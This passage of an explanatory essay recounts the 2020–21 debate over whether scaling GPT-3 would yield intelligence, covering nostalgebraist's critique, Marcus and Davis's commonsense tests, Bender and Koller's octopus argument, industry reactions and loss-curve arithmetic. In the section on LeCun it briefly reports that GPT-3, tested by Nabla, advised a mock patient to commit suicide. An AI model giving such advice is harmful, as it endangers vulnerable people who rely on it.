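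In a review of the essay written around the end of 2021, nostalgebraist admitted that this was his worst misjudgement. He had not understood that OpenAI "really meant it" about few-shot prompts. He had assumed that the company was using them to study the model's properties, when in fact it believed that people would one day operate language models by writing to them. He was "blindsided" when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outsiders as an online service. He also withdrew his complaint about the name and his remark that the paper was close to the least interesting one imaginable. He now thought it was valuable to know what happens across so large a gap in scale, even if the answer was "nothing especially novel". He still believed that scaled-up transformers are fundamentally like small ones, but conceded that he had wrongly treated this as an established consensus.

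He stood by his other criticisms. He thought that calling few-shot prompting "meta-learning" had confused a great many people, and that OpenAI had spent most of a very long paper reproducing what BERT could do. He said that if it takes 175 billion parameters to match BERT by prompting, that is if anything an argument against prompting.

### Food at the end of the maze

By then nostalgebraist had set out his position more fully in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), an unfinished draft from July that he published in November with notes marking what he no longer believed. He thought LessWrong was too impressed by GPT-3 and much of the wider world was not nearly impressed enough.

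nostalgebraist agrees with the enthusiasts that loss will keep falling with more compute and data, and that it could fall all the way to the true unpredictability of text. He also agrees that a model which caught every pattern in its training text would have a large share of all human abilities, since it would have to be able to write a textbook on an obscure branch of mathematics or play every part in a debate among economists. He disagrees with Gwern about how quickly abilities would improve as loss falls. Models might become noticeably smarter with each tenfold increase in compute, or only after a hundred tenfold increases. Gwern had argued that the most valuable abilities lie in the last fractions of a bit of loss, and nostalgebraist points out that if they lie at the very end, no affordable model will reach them.

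The only evidence about speed, he says, is the belief that GPT-3 is meaningfully smarter than GPT-2, and he thinks few-shot scores are a bad way to test that belief because prompting understates what a model can do. A mouse that can solve a maze will do so if there is food at the end, but a prompted language model has no such incentive to give the right answer. It continues text, and because its training text was written by people who could be ignorant and careless, predicting well includes making the mistakes a given writer would make.

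He also argues that testing models with prompts overstates what they gain from size. To do well from a prompt, a model must work out which task the prompt-writer has in mind and then perform it. Larger models are better at both, but readers tend to attribute the whole improvement to performing the task better. Fine-tuning removes the need to work out the task, because the training signal specifies exactly what the researcher wants.

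Most of his evidence comes from two cases. The first is BERT-Large, which, once fine-tuned, did about as well as GPT-3 on most of the GPT-3 paper's tests. nostalgebraist saw two possibilities: GPT-3 was far more capable than its few-shot scores showed, or making the network hundreds of times larger than BERT had added hardly any intelligence. He wrote in July that nobody knew which was true. In November he corrected this, because a paper from March 2021 had found a way to tune the prompt automatically that made GPT models competitive with BERTs of similar size on SuperGLUE. However, he knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

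The other case is a set of experiments by janus, a pseudonymous writer who tried to reproduce OpenAI's translation scores. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 often failed to translate at all, and instead printed a blank line or repeated the French. When it did attempt a translation, the quality seemed to be about the same with or without examples, and a clearly worded request could replace the examples. So the examples mostly indicated that the task was translation, which GPT-3 could already do. This is good evidence about translation, which nobody could learn from a hundred sentence pairs. It is weaker evidence about the unscrambling puzzles, where the instruction alone already made the task explicit.

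nostalgebraist argued that scale mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already have, and he based this on how loss works. Raising the probability of the right token from 1 to 2 per cent reduces the loss at that point by 0.69 nats, exactly as much as raising it from 50 to 100 per cent. Training therefore rewards a model most for fixing its worst weaknesses, and each increase in size goes first into becoming passable at whatever it still does terribly. He expected every skill to appear early in a weak form and then improve gradually. He knew of one exception, arithmetic, and in November he added that he had written this without knowing of BIG-Bench, a large collaborative set of tests. Its preliminary results included two tasks on which scores improved smoothly and two on which they jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

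His own experience supported this view. He had moved his Tumblr bot from a model with 774 million parameters to one with 1.5 billion, then 2.7 and 6.1 billion. He barely noticed a difference after any single step, though the bot did seem a little smarter by the end. By then it had written more than 80,000 posts, and he had read most of them. He could not name one thing the bot had learned to do along the way. It wrote for longer before it stopped making sense. He thought the same was true of GPT-3, and gave a sample that starts as a near-perfect copy of an encyclopedia article on a Harry Potter film. Dumbledore dies in it and later appears in the hospital wing, and the text ends as a cheerful amateur film review.

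Gwern had measured the same improvement by counting how many samples he had to read to find one worth keeping. For poems, he had to read 50 to 100 from the full-sized GPT-2 and about five from GPT-3. nostalgebraist accepted the count but questioned what it meant. A student who gets half the answers on a maths test wrong has usually failed to learn half the material, whereas a language model may get the same problem right one day and wrong another for no apparent reason. In his experience, larger models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were no more sensible.

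He also made predictions, which most participants in this argument avoided:

- Larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal", and people would make wonderful new things with them.
- They would probably automate every routine language task that one could almost imagine automating with GPT-3.
- They would not be smart in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not.
- They would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but would stay weak at it compared with their other abilities, and little would come of it.
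- They might one day be components of a general intelligence.

Later models have reasoned better than the forecast predicted, though not because of size alone. Even in 2021 the argument had a gap. In it, greater reliability counts as a modest gain, which is true for a single sentence. But a program that errs on one step in ten will complete twenty steps without a mistake about 12 per cent of the time, and one that errs on one step in a hundred will do so 82 per cent of the time. De-noising can therefore enable a program to do a long task that it otherwise could not. nostalgebraist had also planned two sections to cast doubt on the evidence that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2, one on benchmarks and one on people's impressions, but never wrote either.

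### Grape juice and a bathing suit

Marcus had no such fondness for GPT-2. He and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review on 22 August 2020, ten weeks after Alexander's post. They doubted that GPT-3 was an important step toward a machine that reasons broadly, as people do.

OpenAI had put off their requests for access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, typed in the prompts for them. Each was the beginning of a little story, which GPT-3 had to continue. The article gives six continuations that went wrong:

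| What the prompt describes | How GPT-3 continued |
|---|---|
| Someone with a cold drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it | The drinker is dead |
| A dining table is too wide for the doorway | The host cuts the door in half with a table saw and removes the top half |
| A lawyer's suit trousers are stained, but a stylish bathing suit is clean | The lawyer wears the bathing suit to court |
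| Someone has not yet collected clothes from the dry cleaner's and asks where they are | "I have a lot of clothes." |
| Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top, because he has one | Penny adds that he will get a top, and Janet says she will get him one |
| Someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette | The cigarette keeps falling on the floor, and a man founds a cremation association |

Marcus and Davis thought that GPT-2 had shown the same weaknesses and that too little had changed. They argued that GPT-3 had learned how people use words in relation to other words but nothing about the world, and that it worked by something like cutting and pasting on a massive scale. In their view, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker was dead because such words often follow a story in which somebody cannot smell a drink and swallows it anyway, whereas an intelligent reader would have considered whether grape juice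 is dangerous.

To their credit, they also published all 157 tests they had run, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). They graded 71 continuations as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed, but call these totals "essentially meaningless". They wrote the prompts to be hard, tried them out on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded those that the game answered sensibly, without recording how many. The tests therefore consist largely of prompts that a version of the same model had already failed once, so the totals don't show how often GPT-3 fails in general.

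The settings also mattered. Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, once at a "temperature" of zero, where the program always picks the most probable token, and once at 0.7, where the choice is partly random. Sorted by setting, the published grades show 48 successes in 82 runs at zero, but only 23 in 75 at 0.7. Two of the six prompts that failed in the magazine succeeded at the other setting. GPT-3 proposed taking the table apart at 0.7, and it had the cigarette butt get stuck in the lemonade glass at zero. The prompts about the grape juice, the bathing suit and the present for Jack failed at both settings, and the one about the dry cleaner's was run only once.

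The full list strengthens Marcus and Davis's explanation in one respect. At temperature zero, the drinker ended up in hospital after drinking bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and died after drinking grape juice. The continuations followed the shape of the story and depended little on what the drink was. But another prompt on the list, a long set of directions to an island, includes a hotel keeper's warning that anyone who reaches a town with a huge stone Masonic lodge has gone too far. The walker daydreams, then looks up to find a granite building with a Masonic sign. GPT-3 correctly continued that this was Gloucester and that the walker had gone too far. That answer is hard to produce by pasting together familiar phrases, and Marcus and Davis rated it among GPT-3's more impressive successes.

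### Whose failure is it?

The obvious reply was that the prompts might be at fault, and people had made it before the article came out. A July 2020 post on the blog arr.am, *Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, makes the same point as Gwern's rule about sampling, that a failure proves only that the prompt did not work. Gwern had been testing the model on logic and common sense since June. The LessWrong post *is gpt 3 capable of reasoning* gave GPT-3 questions that GPT-2 had failed when Marcus asked them. The prompt introduced the speaker as Stephen Hawking, a very smart man who answers clearly and correctly, and GPT-3 handled all of the questions well.

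The grape-juice prompt supports this reply because it reads like the start of a cautionary tale. A writer who mentions that the drinker has a cold and cannot smell anything is normally preparing the reader for poison, and in one run GPT-3 added a moral about knowing what you drink. A death is not an absurd way for such a story to continue, though it would be a ridiculous answer if GPT-3 had been asked whether grape juice is safe.

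Marcus and Davis anticipated the objection and tested it. They put the same story inside an instruction to judge whether various mixtures were dangerous and offered two answers, and GPT-3 correctly answered that the mixture was safe. They argued that this success was worth little because a user cannot know in advance which wording will produce the right answer. In their view, the problem was that the model had "only the dimmest sense" of what its words meant, not that its grammar was poor.

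Here the two sides were answering different questions. One prompt that reliably brings out the fact that grape juice is harmless is enough to show that a network of this kind can contain it. But someone who wants to take advice from the program needs it to work however they word the question, so six silly answers are a real warning. A correct answer to a two-way choice is also weak evidence of knowledge, since guessing would be right half the time. Still, the failures were not enough to support Marcus and Davis's conclusion about what the model lacked.

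They also did not run the 157 tests on GPT-2, so they did not measure how much had changed since that model, which was what Alexander's readers most wanted to know. They wrote that "a hundred times more input data" had helped only a bit. But the parameters, not the data, had grown a hundredfold. Their own figure of 450 gigabytes for GPT-3's training text is about eleven times what GPT-2 had. The educational technologist Stephen Downes replied that all the errors in the article were linguistic mistakes that happened to correspond to factual ones, and so were the kind that another order of magnitude of data would affect.

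Alexander took up the published failures himself in 2022. Davis and Marcus then reran the set on a newer version of GPT-3 at temperature 0.7, and reported 40 successes in 80 (50 per cent) in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022). This was slightly better than their overall 2020 rate of 45 per cent, but much better than the 23 in 75 (31 per cent) they had recorded at that temperature.

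### Meaning from text alone

A list of errors cannot show that a method will never work, because the next model may not make them. That requires an argument about the method itself, and *Climbing towards NLU* offers one. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, wrote the paper with BERT and GPT-2 in mind and presented it at a conference in July 2020. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is generally about something outside language. A language model's training data contains only the words, so they conclude that a system trained only to predict words cannot learn what the words mean, however much text it processes.

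They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns and in time can predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place. Small talk goes well. When the other islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, the octopus can get by with the kind of praise that followed similar news before. Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with only some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, and it has nothing useful to tell her.

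The example is more persuasive about the octopus than about GPT-3. The octopus has overheard two people's conversation, while GPT-3 trained on much of the web, including accounts of bear attacks, advice on surviving them, and many descriptions of what sticks can and cannot do. A system trained on such text could give the islander excellent advice without having touched a stick. Bender and Koller can reply that good advice is still not understanding, since meaning, as they define it, requires a connection to the world that text alone doesn't supply. That reply preserves their principle, but the principle then no longer predicts which tasks a larger model will fail, and Gwern's forecast was about tasks.

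Philosophers disagreed over the same point. In the summer of 2020, the philosophy site Daily Nous published *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a symposium of nine short essays by Annette Zimmermann, Amanda Askell and colleagues. A reader recommended Bender and Koller's paper in the comments. The best-known contributor, David Chalmers of New York University, began as Alexander had, by saying that GPT-3 contained no major new technology. He still thought it was one of the most interesting and important AI systems ever made, because it was showing "hints of general intelligence".

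Chalmers was referring to GPT-3's range. It could write programs from informal instructions, play chess and Go, though not very well, and pick up tasks from a few examples. As a graduate student, he had worked in a laboratory that tested intelligence with letter-string puzzles such as "If *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *iijjkk* become?" His fellow student Melanie Mitchell had spent years writing Copycat, a program that was good at them. Mitchell had now tried the puzzles on GPT-3. It did worse than Copycat but still reasonably well, giving answers such as *iijjll*, although nobody had designed it to solve them.

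Chalmers was fascinated by the prospect of a "mindless path" to general intelligence. Training only analyses the statistics of language, but he thought that doing this really well takes some general intelligence, and that GPT-3 had developed glimmers of it. His view is close to Gwern's view of pretraining, but more cautious. Chalmers expected language models to have limits in principle, perhaps in perception and action, though other mechanisms might make up for them. He thought human-level AI was probably still decades away, but that the timelines were shortening. He left open whether a system that never connects its words to perception or action can understand them, and suspected that GPT-3 and its successors would force philosophers to break the concept of understanding into parts.

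Shannon Vallor, of the University of Edinburgh, was sure that GPT-3 was incapable of understanding. She wrote that understanding is the lifelong work of building and repairing the connections that hold a shared world together, and that no single performance amounts to it. When a colleague had GPT-3 write an essay on whether AI can be conscious, it reversed its position every few sentences, because it was not trying to hold one. She predicted that the next, more powerful version would fail in the same way, because nothing in its design was built to make or repair those connections. Carlos Montemayor, of San Francisco State University, similarly thought that communication depends on the capacity to attend to a shared environment, and that GPT-3 was far from having it.

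Askell worked at OpenAI and so was closer to the technology. She compared fine-tuning to cramming for one exam, and few-shot prompting to walking into a series of exam rooms and doing fairly well after a look at the paper. To check that GPT-3 was not simply repeating things, she invented a language called "Roish" and gave the model a problem in it, and it found the rule. She had begun to doubt that generalising could easily be told apart from recombining familiar patterns, which is a difficulty for Marcus and Davis, whose case depends on the difference. She also acknowledged that GPT-3 was far from human level on most tasks and had no stable beliefs. It wrote favourably about science when a prompt introduced it as Sarah, who likes science, and unfavourably when a prompt introduced it as Bob, who thinks science is nonsense.

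One reader, who had studied how these networks work, objected that several contributors had been too quick to call GPT-3 mindless. To predict the next word, the network builds dozens of internal representations of every word and its relations to the others, and hardly anyone had looked at what those representations contain. On the evidence of 2020, this is the fairest criticism of both camps, since both judged GPT-3 by its outputs. Marcus and Davis concluded from bad outputs that it lacked understanding, while Chalmers saw a glimmer of intelligence in good ones.

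### Where the argument breaks

None of these sceptics disputes that GPT-3 is a much larger GPT-2 and predicts text better. nostalgebraist also accepts that the loss curve will continue, that somebody will pay to train the larger models, and that a perfect predictor of text would be intelligent. He rejects only the most ambitious reading of the last step in the six-step argument for a larger model. He thinks the next model will be better, but mainly because it will do more reliably what GPT-2 could already do, and that an affordable amount of compute will not achieve much more than that.

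Marcus also accepts that performance improves. Alexander quotes him in *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling* as granting that for any given example "the probability of a correct answer has gone up". Marcus denies that this improvement leads to understanding, however fast it comes, because he thinks a system that learns only how words go together is learning the wrong thing. Bender and Koller argue for this view in principle. They consider the pretraining thesis, which Gwern called "logically impeccable", logically flawed, whereas nostalgebraist objects only that nobody knows how long it would take.

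## How the AI industry read GPT-3

OpenAI's own researchers agreed with the sceptics on several points. In the limitations section of the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues wrote that the model repeats and contradicts itself over long passages and seemed to have special trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge. They also had doubts about the training method, which gives every token equal weight whether or not it matters. They added that a useful assistant may have to pursue goals, which takes more than predicting text, and that a model trained only on text lacks a great deal of context about the physical world. They concluded that scaling up prediction alone "is likely to hit limits" and would probably need to be combined with another approach.

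The complaint about equal weight and Gwern's argument about the last fractions of a bit both concern the fact that serious mistakes barely raise the average loss. Gwern thought this explained why the final gains matter most, while Brown and colleagues saw a flaw in the training objective. Both can be right, in which case the practical question is how much compute it takes to remove errors that training penalises lightly.

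"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" suggested learning the model's objective from people, fine-tuning it with reinforcement learning, and adding images. Each of these remedies builds on a large pretrained model, and the future system Gwern imagined had much the same parts. A researcher could therefore accept everything in the paper's limitations section and still want a larger GPT.

Some of OpenAI's leaders sounded bolder in interviews that Gwern quotes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and one of the GPT-3 paper's authors, said that work on neural networks had long lacked data, compute and the "conviction" that combining the two would succeed. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, recalled that when the company trained a program to play the video game Dota 2, the team kept waiting for "the magic to run out", but it did not.

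### Selling GPT-3 and playing it down

On 11 June 2020, the day after Alexander's post, OpenAI opened a private trial of its first commercial product. Customers sent text over the internet to models in the GPT-3 family, which returned a continuation. OpenAI (2020) said revenue from the service would help cover the costs of its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone.

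OpenAI also gave three reasons for selling access to the models instead of publishing them, as it had eventually done with GPT-2. Sales would pay for research. The models were so expensive to run that few organisations except large companies could have used a published copy. And OpenAI could cut off a customer who used the service for spam or harassment, but it could not recall a published model.

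These reasons show how OpenAI meant to pay for a larger model, but not whether that model would be better. DeepMind could rely on Google's money, but OpenAI had no such parent. Gwern points out that it had set up a for-profit company under its nonprofit to take investment. He expected scale to produce new abilities, which would bring in money for more scale.

In July a developer named Sharif Shameem posted a demonstration of GPT-3 that spread widely and attracted venture capitalists' attention. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on Twitter that "The GPT-3 hype is way too much." In the same remark, which Mind Matters (2020) quotes from a 20 July article in *The Independent*, Altman called GPT-3 impressive but said that it had serious weaknesses and "sometimes makes very silly mistakes". He added that AI was going to change the world and that GPT-3 was only a very early stage of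 that change.

Altman's remark is consistent with a plan to build larger models. He was rating the current product, while OpenAI's plans depended on how fast its products were improving. If they were improving quickly, he could find GPT-3 mediocre and still have good reason to build the next model. Modesty also suited OpenAI, which was running a trial with a waiting list and had little to gain from customers who expected a thinking machine. The remark is therefore weak evidence that larger models would stop improving. It is no evidence that they would keep improving either, since a chief executive who needs investors can be expected to say that AI will change the world.

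OpenAI did not announce a larger model that summer. It came closest in September, when OpenAI (2020) promised to offer GPT-3 "and future models" through its service. However, Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the company in 2019, according to Engadget's *Microsoft licenses the breakthrough natural language AI GPT-3*. That was enough to train GPT-3 two hundred times at Gwern's estimate of about $5 million per training run.

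### Microsoft's exclusive licence

A deal announced in September gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3. OpenAI's other customers could still send prompts to the model, while Microsoft could use the technology itself in its own products and for customers of Azure, its cloud-computing business.

Microsoft (2020) explained the purchase by comparing AI to the personal computer, the mobile phone and the internet. It believed AI was becoming a "platform" on which other people build products, and wrote that such a platform required "unprecedented computing horsepower". It also believed that most of what GPT-3 could do was still unimagined.

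Microsoft had an obvious commercial interest in this reading because it rents out computing power. It had become OpenAI's only cloud supplier under its 2019 investment, and OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on a supercomputer that Microsoft built for it. If models kept growing, Microsoft would sell more computing power through Azure, whether or not the models became intelligent.

The timing also limits what can be inferred from the deal. Microsoft invested about a year before the GPT-3 paper appeared and announced the supercomputer in May 2020, the same month as the paper, so neither could have been a response to the published results. Only the licence came afterwards, and Microsoft could have wanted it simply because GPT-3 was already useful for summarising documents or writing code. Microsoft's announcement contains no forecast about the gains from further scaling.

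### What investors and developers saw

Venture capitalists were interested in how GPT-3 would affect the cost of starting a company. In *16 Minutes on the News #37*, a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (Chen and Chokshi, 2020), Frank Chen imagined a startup that raises $10 million and spends half of it on collecting data, hiring machine-learning specialists and renting processors. If the startup could instead show a few examples to a future version of GPT-3, that $5 million might shrink to $100,000. Chen said more than once that it was too early to tell whether this would work. He was also amazed that a model trained on text had learned two-digit addition, and wondered whether this was the beginning of a general intelligence, though he noted that GPT-3 failed with four digits.

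Union Square Ventures, another investment firm, was more definite. USV's *Some Thoughts on GPT-3*, posted on 27 July 2020, called the model "a major step forward". Its author expected customer-support workers to handle far more requests by checking GPT-3's drafts, and programmers to hand the model the tedious work of coding user interfaces.

Both firms make money by backing startups, so they gain when startups become cheaper to build and when other people are excited about them. The USV post's author had a further interest, since he twice mentions his own book, which argues that technology will reduce the need for human labour. None of this makes the predictions wrong, but they were about products, and an investor could hold them without any opinion on scaling laws. Chen's example came closest to the scaling argument, because he expected the savings to come from a later version, not GPT-3.

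Developers who had used the model were harder to impress. Max Woolf, who had written popular tools for GPT-2 and blogs as minimaxir (2020), tested GPT-3 in July by having it write jokes in the style of his own tweets. He judged 30 to 40 per cent of them usable, against 5 to 10 per cent with GPT-2. This large improvement agrees with what Gwern found when he counted poems. But Woolf considered a program that fails 60 to 70 per cent of the time "patently unsuitable" for a finished product, and the demonstrations on Twitter hid the failures because people posted their best results.

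Woolf's two conclusions differ because a person can throw away bad outputs without losing anything, while an application that has to show its user the first answer cannot. At his rates, a person needs about three tries to get a good joke from GPT-3 and about thirteen to get one from GPT-2.

Speed and price also worried Woolf. Users had to wait for the output, and if a web component took three attempts, a programmer might be better off writing it by hand. OpenAI had not yet said what the service would cost, and Woolf thought the price could put most startups that relied on it out of business. Brown and colleagues had themselves called models of this size expensive and inconvenient to run, although they estimated that the electricity to generate a hundred pages of text cost only a few cents.

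Woolf's other objection challenged the investors' central argument. Everyone who used the service had the same model, and a rival could work out a company's prompts from its outputs. The same things that made a product cheap to build would therefore let rivals copy it cheaply. Chokshi raised this possibility on the podcast when she spoke of a race to the bottom, and Chen responded by pointing again to the savings.

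GPT-3 also produced offensive text. When Woolf asked for tweets in the style of one deliberately edgy account, he got racist and sexist text that took him a long time to clean up. Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, got antisemitic tweets from an application built on GPT-3, and in August Synced (2020) listed him among the model's critics.

Even so, Woolf admitted that GPT-3's success had left him with little motivation to continue his GPT-2 projects, because nobody would choose them now. This admission is more telling than his praise because it went against his own interest.

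Some of his fears about the business proved too pessimistic. By March 2021, OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported more than 300 applications and an average output of 4.5 billion words a day. Many developers evidently found the speed and price acceptable. These usage figures come from the seller, however, and don't show how many of the applications made money or how much of the text was good.

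### The laboratories that had not built one

In his essay, Gwern said he did not think Google had a secret GPT-3 of its own, even though its researchers had invented the transformer and it had more computing power than OpenAI. Google Brain, its main AI laboratory, and DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned, had the hardware, budgets and people, but he thought they "lack a vision". He considered Google Brain too practical to spend heavily on a speculative idea unless the result might go into something like Google Translate. DeepMind held the weak scaling hypothesis and was trying to invent the parts of a mind one by one. He thought OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind at that, so OpenAI had little to lose by betting on scale.

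Gwern supported this by observing on 26 October 2020 that, five months after the GPT-3 paper, no other model had come near GPT-3 or even passed the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG.

Gwern was counting only dense models, which use all of their parameters on every token. Google had been working on mixture-of-experts models, such as GShard, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many parts. Gwern left these out because most of their parameters do nothing for any given token, so their totals look more impressive than they are. Excluding them makes for a fair comparison with GPT-3, but it also leaves out the main way Google's models were visibly getting bigger.

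Before GPT-3, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had all built models much larger than GPT-2. Only OpenAI had increased the size of the largest dense model tenfold in one step, and it did so on the basis of a scaling curve.

The next day, 27 October, Yann LeCun wrote in a public post that GPT-3 was "not very good" at answering questions or holding a conversation. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Facebook, which could also have afforded a GPT-3, and his post is better evidence of disbelief than any count of models. The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020) quotes his main argument, that trying to reach intelligence by scaling up language models is "like building high-altitude airplanes to go to ...". He wrote that the aeroplanes might break altitude records, but that reaching the moon would take a completely different approach.

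LeCun pointed to tests by Nabla, a medical technology company that two of his former Facebook colleagues helped found. Nabla tried GPT-3 on a range of health care tasks. It seemed helpful for finding information in long documents and for basic appointment booking, though it overlooked one patient's statement that he had to leave by six o'clock. It failed to add up a medical bill. In the worst case, it advised a mock patient to commit suicide. Robitzki's *The “Godfather of AI” Just Trashed GPT-3* also quotes LeCun's complaint that people had "completely unrealistic expectations" of large language models.

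Nabla's results were a good reason to keep GPT-3 away from patients, and OpenAI's guidelines already ruled out medical diagnosis. But the results didn't test the comparison with aeroplanes, because Nabla didn't run the same cases on smaller models to see whether the failures became rarer with size. The comparison implies that larger models will keep breaking records, but that the records won't lead to intelligence.

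LeCun and the GPT-3 researchers disagreed less than the headlines suggest, because Brown and colleagues also doubted in their paper that prediction alone would be enough. But they wanted to add the missing parts to a large language model, while LeCun thought a language model was the wrong starting point.

Still, LeCun spoke for himself and worked for neither of the laboratories Gwern had in mind. Google co-founder Sergey Brin later admitted the company's mistakes in a talk to students that the Stanford Technology Ventures Program (2025) hosted in December 2025. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes him as saying that Google "for sure messed up". Brin said that after publishing the transformer paper in 2017, the company underinvested, did not take the idea all that seriously and did not necessarily put money into scaling the compute.

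Brin's account supports Gwern's, and Brin had no motive to flatter OpenAI. But he was speaking with hindsight, after a rival had made a fortune from Google's invention. He also gave a second reason for Google's absence, while Gwern had explained it only by a lack of belief in scale. Brin said Google had been too scared to put chatbots in front of the public "because chatbots say dumb things". A company can hold back a product for that reason while believing firmly in scale.

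DeepMind's record fits Gwern's claim less well. In December 2021 it published *Scaling Language Models*, which describes Gopher, a dense model with 280 billion parameters. DeepMind seems to have started work on Gopher fairly soon after GPT-3 appeared. A laboratory may take a year or more to publish such a project, so five months without a rival model could not show what DeepMind's researchers believed.

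The paper is measured in tone, calling language modelling "a step towards intelligent communication systems". Gopher beat the best earlier results on most of the 152 tasks. The gains from scale were largest in reading comprehension, fact-checking and the detection of toxic language, and smaller in logic and mathematics. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, whom Gwern had singled out as a believer in assembling a mind from parts, is a co-author. He need not have changed his mind, since a very large language model could be one of those parts.

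### From Gopher to the data centres of 2026

By May 2022 most of the holdouts were scaling up language models too. Gwern wrote that month that several organisations had built their own GPT-3s and that DeepMind and Google Brain were now prioritising scaling. Google had LaMDA, a model for conversation, and PaLM, which was three times the size of GPT-3. Facebook, whose chief AI scientist had compared this approach to flying an aeroplane to the moon, was releasing a large language model called OPT to the public. Gwern expected $10 million training runs to become an ordinary business expense soon.

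He also expected the large companies to keep these models behind the scenes for fear of bad publicity, and in 2025 he called this his most important wrong prediction. The release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 proved him wrong. Gwern describes ChatGPT as a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient web page, and says that nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular it would be. Google responded by merging Google Brain with DeepMind and having the combined laboratory work on a competitor, Gemini.

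In 2020 he had asked whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a Sputnik moment, a reference to the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into a space race. That alarm came two and a half years later, in response to a product rather than the loss curve, which had been public the whole time.

Spending has since grown beyond any sum discussed in 2020. By 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta (formerly Facebook) were together spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and other equipment. That spending is not directly comparable with the cost of training GPT-3, because the buildings and machines last for years and the companies also use them to run models for customers.

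Spending on this scale shows that the companies believe in something, and it is stronger evidence than a press release because it is expensive to fake. But it is harder to tell what they believe. A company may build data centres because it expects larger models to be smarter, because it has more customers than its machines can serve, or because it is afraid to let a competitor get ahead. Microsoft had a reason to want large models even if they never improved. And if the directors of four companies watch one another closely, their decisions are weaker evidence than four independent judgements would be.

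The spending is some evidence of whether the 2020 reading was right. If Gopher or PaLM had failed to improve on smaller models, Google would have known first and had good reason to stop. Its decision to continue is mild evidence that greater scale was still bringing some kind of improvement, though a company that fears its rivals may carry on despite disappointing results. OpenAI's early investment is even weaker evidence, since the company made it before the results were in. The models themselves are much stronger evidence than the budgets, because researchers can compare the models' loss and test scores with what the 2020 curves predicted.

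## Did the returns to scale diminish?

Much of the 2020 dispute turns on one line in a graph. Brown and colleagues plotted loss against compute for the eight GPT-3 models and six tiny ones, the smallest with only 100,000 parameters. A model's loss drops fast early in training and then levels off, so each model traces its own curve. The lower edge of all these curves shows the best loss that any of the models reached for a given amount of compute, and it lies close to a power law:

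L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

L is the loss in nats per token and C is the compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the formula gives a loss of 2.57 × 3,640^−0.048, or about 1.73.

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), or 0.895, a cut of about 10 per cent. The cut is the same whether compute rises from 10 to 100 or from 10,000 to 100,000. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.048) times the compute, which is nearly 1.9 million times. The table extends the formula beyond GPT-3, using Gwern's estimate that GPT-3 cost $5 million and assuming that computing never gets cheaper:

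| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Predicted loss (nats per token) | Fall from the row above | Cost at GPT-3's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,640 (GPT-3) | 1.73 | | $5 million |
| 36,400 | 1.55 | 0.18 | $50 million |
| 364,000 | 1.39 | 0.16 | $500 million |
| 3,640,000 | 1.24 | 0.15 | $5 billion |

The step from GPT-3 to the second row costs an extra $45 million and lowers the loss by 0.18 nats. The next step costs an extra $450 million and lowers it by 0.16 nats, so each dollar buys about an eleventh as much improvement. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by nearly the same amount, so the improvement per unit of compute falls steeply. Both patterns already held for the smallest models on the graph.

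An economist would call these diminishing returns, but a machine-learning researcher who plots the same numbers on logarithmic axes sees a straight line and concludes that nothing has diminished. Gwern meant the straight line, which he called "roughly logarithmic/power-law". His claim that gains had not begun to need increases "vastly beyond feasibility" was about budgets. He thought someone could still afford the next few steps, and he never denied that each step costs ten times as much as the last.

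Bisk and colleagues, who saw diminishing returns in the spring of 2020, also counted by multiples of size, but they measured accuracy on LAMBADA. Doubling a model's size had raised accuracy by 1.5 points. GPT-3, with no examples in its prompt, then scored 8.2 points higher than Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model. GPT-3 was about 3.4 doublings larger, so the gain was about 2.4 points per doubling. Different companies built these models in different ways, so the rise from 1.5 to 2.4 means little, but it is no sign of a slowdown. nostalgebraist accepted the loss curve but questioned how many tenfold steps it would take before anyone noticed a smarter model.

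### Did GPT-3 halve GPT-2's loss?

Gwern made the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 sound larger than it was. He wrote that GPT-2 had a loss of about 3.3 and that GPT-3 "halved that loss to ~1.73". He then asked what might emerge if later models cut the loss by another third or half.

The two numbers are in different units: 3.3 is in bits and 1.73 is in nats. Gwern got 3.3 from GPT-2's perplexity, which is another way to express loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. He took the base-2 logarithm of 10, which gives 3.32 bits. The 1.73 comes from an OpenAI formula that continues the curve in the company's January 2020 scaling-law paper, which defines loss in nats. In nats, a perplexity of 10 is a loss of 2.30, and the fall from 2.30 to 1.73 is about a quarter.

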